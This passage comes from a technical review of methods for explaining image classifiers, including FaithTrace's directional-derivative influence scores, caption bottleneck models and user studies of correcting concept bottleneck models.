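In another example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether there was a storm, and CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the sentence may reveal a shortcut, in which the classifier responds to the missing colour instead of the clouds. The measured score supports only the "yes", not the reason, but the hypothesis is a good one, and adding colour to the photograph would test it.

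They did make one comparison that includes the reasons. They used LIME, which alters the input to find influential words and image regions, to analyse the classifier's predictions. A vision-language model then ranked the explanations by how well they matched LIME's results. CAuSE scored 1.01 to 1.15 on the three datasets, and the other versions scored 0.67 to 0.98. CAuSE's advantage is modest, since three equally good explanations would score 1 each.

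### FaithTrace: how a phrase affects the class score

FaithTrace, the method from *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), tests each phrase on the classifier's own head by changing the features slightly to fit the phrase better and measuring whether the class score rises. CLIP still connects features to words, through the affine map used in Text-To-Concept, but no longer determines which phrase is the explanation.

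To find the right change, let u = Wz + b be the mapped feature vector, û the same vector scaled to length 1, and t the phrase's text vector, also of length 1. Their similarity is s = t · û. The direction that raises it most is its gradient:

1. With respect to u, the gradient is (t − sû)/|u|. The subtraction removes the part of t that already points along u, because making u longer does not change its angle to t.
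2. Since u depends on z through W, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the features: v = Wᵀ(t − sû)/|u|.
3. Dividing v by its length gives the direction v̂, so that phrases don't score higher merely because their gradients are longer.

If g(z) is the score of the predicted class, a small step ε in this direction changes it by

g(z + εv̂) − g(z) ≈ ε ∇g(z) · v̂

Dividing by ε and letting ε approach zero gives the directional derivative

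influence = ∇g(z) · v̂

which is the rate at which the class score rises as the features move towards the phrase. For a linear head, the gradient ∇g(z) is simply the list of class weights w, so the influence is w · v̂.

In the earlier example of the cat and the cushions, with features (1, 3) and class weights (2, 0), FaithTrace chooses "whiskers", whereas plain similarity favoured "cushions" by 0.95 to 0.32. For "whiskers", t − sû is (0.9, −0.3), which becomes (0.95, −0.32) when scaled to length 1, so the influence is 2 · 0.95 = 1.9. For "cushions", the direction is opposite, so the influence is −1.9.

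The example also shows that a negative score does not prove that the classifier counts a property against the class. The cushion feature has a weight of zero, so cushions count neither for nor against the cat. "Cushions" gets a negative score only because this picture becomes more similar to the word by losing some of its whisker feature.

A high influence does not prove that the property is in the picture either. The score measures what would happen if the features moved further towards the phrase. In the goldfinch table from the first section, this corresponds to a concept's weight, not the weight multiplied by the concept score. "Yellow belly" could have a large influence on "goldfinch" even when a branch hides the belly. Candidate phrases written from the picture reduce this risk, but most candidates come from the class name alone.

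### Selecting and grading by the same score

The next table shows the average influence of each method's top phrase for a ResNet-50 over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and how often that influence was negative.

| Method | Average influence | Negative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the candidates | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

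FaithTrace cannot lose this comparison, because all methods choose from the same kind of list and FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest influence, which is what the table measures. The figures are still useful for judging the other methods, since more than a third of Text-To-Concept's top phrases and a quarter of TEXTER's have a negative influence. FaithTrace's 3.6% are the pictures whose list had no phrase with a positive influence.

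Most candidates in the first row appear to lower the class score, which is surprising because they are properties that language models associate with the predicted class or the picture. The measure itself may cause some of this. CLIP's text and image vectors lie in separate regions, so a step towards any phrase includes the same shift towards the text region, which may lower the class score whatever the phrase means.

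A second measure takes larger steps, from 1% to 32% of the length of the feature vector, both towards the phrase and away from it. With a linear head, a longer step in the same direction only multiplies the change in the class score, so this alone would add nothing. The new information comes from replacing the class score with

confidence = σ(class score − highest score of any other class)

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. "Feathers" might raise the scores for goldfinch and warbler equally, and the confidence would then stay the same. A phrase does well only if it favours the predicted class over its closest rival.

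FaithTrace came first on this measure, although it did not use it to select its phrases. With the top three phrases for the ResNet-50, steps towards FaithTrace's phrases raised the confidence by a total of 0.032, compared with 0.010 for TEXTER and 0.002 for random phrases. Steps away lowered it by 0.048, compared with 0.022 and 0.009. FaithTrace's phrases therefore help to separate the class from its rivals, but the effect is small, since even the total of 0.048 is less than one percentage point for each of the six steps.

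Both measures also use the same direction v̂, so if the affine map connects "yellow belly" to features that respond to a feeder, the phrase will look influential in both. To check what the directions represent, the researchers moved the original features a large step along v̂ and generated images whose features matched the result. For "vibrant blue plumage", the generated image emphasised blue and feather-like structures. This check is relevant, but a few chosen examples can't show how often the map is wrong.

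The explanations of mistakes may be the most useful. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, the other two methods returned "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", while FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training pictures of this heron show wetlands, so the background may well have caused the error. Placing the same jay against a different background would test this without relying on CLIP or the map.

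### Replacing the text and adding a phrase

When a classifier takes text as input, researchers can change the text directly, without needing a map between features and words. They have done this with both bottleneck designs that generate sentences. The classifier in the explanation bottleneck model also receives the image features, while the one in the Caption Bottleneck Model receives only captions.

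| Model and images | Change to the text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation bottleneck, birds | random words instead of the explanation | 81.0% | 44.4% |
| Explanation bottleneck, birds | human description instead of the explanation | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| Caption bottleneck, flowers | one phrase of the true class added | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Caption bottleneck, CIFAR-100 | one phrase of the true class added | 62.3% | 75.2% |
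| Caption bottleneck, birds | one phrase of the true class added | 41.7% | 55.5% |

Yamaguchi and Nishida conclude from the first two rows that predictions depend largely on the explanation and that the explanation is reliable. The drop of almost 37 points shows that the text affects the predictions. But the classifier still classifies 44.4% of the birds correctly when the text is meaningless, almost certainly by using the image features.

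The drop probably also overstates how much information the text contributes. The random words come from the entire vocabulary and are unlike anything the classifier received in training, so they may disrupt it. The version trained without the penalty produced gibberish but still recognised 61.9% of the birds. A fairer replacement would be a fluent description of a different bird. Most of the swapped captions in the LIDE test were of this kind, and accuracy fell by only 8.6 points.

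Human descriptions raised accuracy by 1.2 points, which suggests that the classifier can use better text. But the gain is small, and replacing a whole sentence can't show which part mattered. If the explanation is "a small green and yellow bird on a wire fence", the useful test is to change only "yellow", then only "fence".

Cagliyan and colleagues come closer to this. They took the test pictures from the 20 classes their model misclassified most often and added the top phrase of the correct class to each caption. The gain of 12 to 14 points must come from the added words, because the classifier receives only text.

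The phrases' strong effect is expected, though, because the erasure test had already ranked them by how much they affect the correct class's score. Adding the top phrase and finding that the score rises largely repeats that measurement in reverse.

Choosing the phrase also requires knowing the correct class. The radiologists' corrections for the knee X-rays came from the images, but nobody checks whether this phrase is true of the picture. It therefore works as a hint about the class, and adding the class name would presumably work even better. Even with the hint, the model misclassified 44.5% of the birds.

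Adding the top phrase of a wrong class would be more informative. If the prediction then moves to that class, the phrase has a specific effect that doesn't depend on the researcher knowing the answer. Adding a true phrase that many species share would show whether any extra description helps. These tests would show which words the text classifier relies on, but not why the captioner wrote them.

### Similarity, fluency and attention

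CLIP-Score, the usual measure of similarity between image and text, does not take the classifier into account. If one classifier recognises a goldfinch by its yellow belly and another by a feeder in the image, "yellow belly" gets the same score as an explanation of either. Any measure that uses only the image and the text has this limitation. A high score can support the claim that the text is true of the image, and a low score can indicate an invented detail, but neither shows what drove the prediction.

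Fluency is even less related to faithfulness, because perplexity depends only on the text, not on the picture or the classifier. A clumsy sentence that names the real reason can have a higher (worse) perplexity than a smooth one that doesn't. Readers may find fluent text more convincing, so it is important to measure fluency and faithfulness separately.

Attention weights look more promising because they come from inside the classifier. A transformer, the type of network used in most text classifiers, repeatedly updates each word's vector by mixing in information from the other words, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. For the photograph of a yellow-bellied flycatcher, Yamaguchi and Nishida's model displays weights of 0.39 for the small green and yellow bird, 0.32 for the leaves and 0.21 for the wire fence.

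These proportions show how much the network mixes in from each phrase, but not how much each phrase affects the class score. Suppose "fence" has a weight of 0.9 and "yellow" a weight of 0.1. If the vector for "fence" would add 0.1 to the class score at full weight and the vector for "yellow" would add 5, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so "yellow" adds more than five times as much despite its smaller weight. The displayed weights also come from a middle layer, where each vector already contains information from other words, and later layers change it further. In this model, the image features can affect the class as well. Erasing "fence" and running the classifier again would measure the word's effect more directly.

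Yamaguchi and Nishida also turn the attention between words and image regions into heat maps, and evaluate the maps by comparing them with outlines of the main object. Training the captioner raised the average overlap from 57.9% to 60.8%. However, if a classifier recognises goldfinches by the feeder, a faithful map would highlight the feeder and do badly on this test.

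## Usefulness: whether people can check and correct the model

An explanation is useful if people do better with it than with the prediction alone. They might notice that the prediction is wrong, correct the concept that caused the mistake, or make a better decision. Ratings of how clear or convincing an explanation is don't measure this.

A faithful explanation can still be too long to be useful. Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts, so the complete explanation of one class score is a sum of 112 products. That sum is exactly what the head computes, but a person checking it must look for 112 properties in the photograph.

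### How many concepts people can check

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how people cope with longer lists of concepts. One of their examples explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 concepts, whose weights range from 4.2 for "bed" down to −0.1 for "flower".

They recruited 125 people online and showed each ten pictures of scenes. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, and a program used their marks to compute scores for four possible classes. A fourth group saw example pictures of each class instead of concepts and guessed the class. The last column of the table shows how often the class reached through the marks or guesses matched the model's prediction.

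| Explanation | Median time per picture | Present concepts recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which marking the concepts correctly would have led to the model's prediction, so every miss in the first three rows happened because participants misjudged concepts. At the pace of the 32-concept group, checking 112 concepts would take almost three minutes per picture.

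Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how many predictions each length explained correctly. The most popular choice was 16, which 33% preferred, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32, but nearly three quarters of the participants preferred 16 or fewer. Developers looking for faults in a model may accept longer explanations than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

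### Two studies of decision support

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) limited its models to six concepts for this reason. Its two studies had 705 lay participants in total. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, with concepts such as "striped chest". Emails are more familiar than sparrows, but their concepts are vaguer. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for the sparrows and 74% for the emails.

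Each participant judged ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The model was wrong about two of the ten. The table shows the participants' accuracy with different kinds of help.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that people can switch on or off | 83% | 83% |

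For the emails, every kind of help improved accuracy significantly, with no significant differences between them. For the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but they did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the predicted class. Even the best groups scored only about three points higher than the 80% they would have got by copying every prediction from the model.

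People mostly used the switches as intended. For the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. Sparrow participants got 88% of the pictures right when they changed something and 79% when they didn't. There was no such difference for the emails.

About a third of the participants who could switch concepts never did. Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above that of the group shown only the predicted class. But the people who switched concepts may also be more careful than those who didn't. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because excluding the same kind of participant from the email task brought no comparable gain. Excluding them still raised the odds of a right answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of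 people without help, so carefulness remains a plausible part of the explanation.

The switches also did not fully protect people from the model's mistakes. On the sparrows the model got wrong, people with switches were right 60% of the time, compared with about 69% for people without help. The second figure is an estimate from the published averages, and rounding makes it uncertain by several points. The difference was not significant.

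The switches also show each concept only as present or absent, while the model uses graded values, so two pictures with the same concepts switched on can get different predictions. The instructions warned participants about this.

Both tasks had only two classes, and Bogani and colleagues chose sparrow pictures in which all six features were visible, so participants never had to deal with a hidden feature. They also excluded 38% of the participants in the sparrow task, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of these failures were in the group without help. The people left in that group were probably unusually attentive, in which case the study understates the benefit of the model.

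### Corrections when the true concepts are known

With real pictures, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the person, the concept list or the model. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, therefore generated pictures of fictional robots from a known rule. A robot gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 for knees and 2 for elbows, and every robot loses another 16.5. If the total is positive, the robot is almost always a "Glorp", and otherwise a "Drent".

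They trained concept bottleneck models on several concept sets. The ideal set contains seven of the eight body parts in the rule, leaving out the elbows. The discovered set contains the concepts annotators would list after looking at the training images. The other three sets use Label-free CBM's method, which ties concepts to images with CLIP. One reuses the discovered concepts, one comes from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one consists of single words ranked by CLIP.

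The table shows class accuracy before and after a program, not a person, corrected the concepts to their true values. The program corrected only robots whose predictions seemed likely to change as a result.

| Concept set | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
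| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%. Only the model with the ideal set overtook it, and one correction per robot was enough.

The discovered set falls short because of the feet. The robots have ten foot shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures contain only six, and the discovered set has one concept for each of those. If a robot has any other foot shape, all six foot concepts are correctly "absent", and the model cannot represent whether the feet are pointy. For example, a robot with a closed mouth, a round body and pointy feet, and none of the other parts in the rule, has a total of 6 + 6 + 8 − 16.5 = 3.5, so it is a Glorp. Without the 8 points for the feet, the total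 would be −4.5, which would make it a Drent.

Such unfamiliar feet occur on 40% of the test robots. With every concept corrected, the model correctly classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest, compared with 91% and 93% for the ideal set. Correcting concepts cannot fix this mistake, because every concept on the list already has its true value.

### Why a true correction can do harm

With the language model's concepts, substituting the true values lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. The cause is leakage. Suppose a model tells goldfinches from yellow warblers only by "yellow belly" scores of 0.9 and 0.8, as in the earlier example, and a user correctly confirms that a warbler's belly is yellow. The program replaces 0.8 with a standard high value, such as 0.95, which erases the small difference that the head relied on and changes the prediction to "goldfinch".

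Skirzyński and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the model's graded concept scores with standard values for its own yes-or-no answers, so that no answer changed. Accuracy on the affected robots still fell by 7.8 points, the same amount as with the true values. For the ideal and discovered sets, this replacement made no difference, while the true values raised accuracy on the affected robots by 25 and 28 points, respectively.

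On real pictures too, corrections raised the accuracy of models trained on human concept labels and lowered that of Label-free CBM. On images of skin lesions, correcting all seven concepts raised the accuracy of a model trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. Label-free CBM started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after two corrections and ended at 68.8%. On 25 bird species, the model trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%, while Label-free CBM fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. The bird figures come from a single training run, but the contrast is large.

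### Who makes the corrections

The people or programs that correct a model make mistakes too. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert that was 80% accurate on every concept with a language model that was about 80% accurate overall. With one correction per robot on the ideal set, the expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while the language model lowered it to 83.9%.

The bottleneck model recognised knees no better than chance, so knees were the concept that most needed correcting, but the language model did no better than chance on them either. When the researchers swapped only the two helpers' answers about knees, the results reversed, to 84.0% for the expert and 88.5% for the language model. A helper's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the concepts the model gets wrong.

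Skirzyński and colleagues also measured usefulness as saved work. Their second task is to check Sudoku boards, with 27 concepts for whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. The model has to hand uncertain boards to a person, and its threshold for doing so aims at 99% accuracy on the rest. The measure is

work saved = share of boards decided − average share of concepts that a person checked

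With sharp pictures, the bottleneck model decided 79.8% of the boards without help, while an ordinary network decided 2.6%. When a person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain board, the work saved rose to 81.9%. It fell to 74.5% when the person could check every concept, because the model remained uncertain about many boards even then. These changes are small compared with the variation between training runs. The bottleneck model's large advantage probably depends on the task, in which the label follows exactly from conditions that a person can check one by one.

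### Few studies with experts

Few studies have tested concept explanations on the experts who might use them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Six used concept-based explanations, and only two used concept bottlenecks. In the largest of the six, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of ultrasound images useful in about three quarters of cases. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the clinicians' decisions improved. In a study with only six clinicians, explanations that included concept scores increased their confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

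In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures of skin lesions with help from a model whose 22 concept scores they could adjust with sliders. Seven doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes, of which 14 changed the model's prediction. The changes often made the concept scores more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnosis. The doctors who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the pictures correctly, and the others 78.0%. Because no group worked without the model, the study can't show whether the model helped the doctors.

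Furby and colleagues argue that one benefit of the sliders is helping doctors judge when to trust the model. When doctors left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the pictures in the study. When they moved a slider, they agreed with its original prediction 66% of the time. However, doctors probably move the sliders when they already disagree with the model, so the sliders may not have caused the lower agreement. In a companion study, 104 lay people played blackjack with a model's advice. Those who saw the model's concepts played significantly better than those who saw only its suggested move, but correcting the concepts brought no significant further improvement.

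An expert may also get most of the benefit from the prediction alone. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant further improvement.

### Correcting a score, a phrase or a sentence

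The form of an explanation determines what a person can correct. A score for a short concept is the easiest to correct, because the weights determine exactly how each class score changes. People can usually judge whether a property is present, but can hardly tell whether its score should be 0.8 or 0.9. On/off switches therefore suit this judgement better than sliders, although they can't represent intermediate cases, such as a half-hidden belly.

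A longer phrase may have no correct value. If a sparrow has a brown head without stripes, "brown head with white stripes" is half true, so setting it to either 0 or 1 would be misleading. Splitting the phrase into two concepts would solve this, but the classifier has no weights for the new concepts until someone retrains it.

A sentence gives the user the most freedom to make corrections. The user can change "yellow" to "grey" or add a detail that nobody put on a list, such as a robot's pointy feet. But the user has no table of weights for predicting what an edit will do, and the text classifier may react to the new wording as well as to the new fact. In CaBM, the user also has to edit several captions, because their scores are averaged. If deleting "bright yellow belly" from one of five captions lowers that caption's score for "goldfinch" by 2.1, the average falls by only 0.42. A classifier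 that also receives the image features, as in an explanation bottleneck model, may keep its prediction even after the user corrects the sentence.

A post-hoc explanation can help developers discover a shortcut and retrain the classifier, but a user can't correct a single prediction by editing it.

Evidence on how well people correct sentences is especially scarce. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* measured how accurately physicians diagnosed 20 cases with different formats of written explanation. A test of correction would instead put false details into some captions, count how many of those details readers find, and measure how often the readers' edits lead to the right class.
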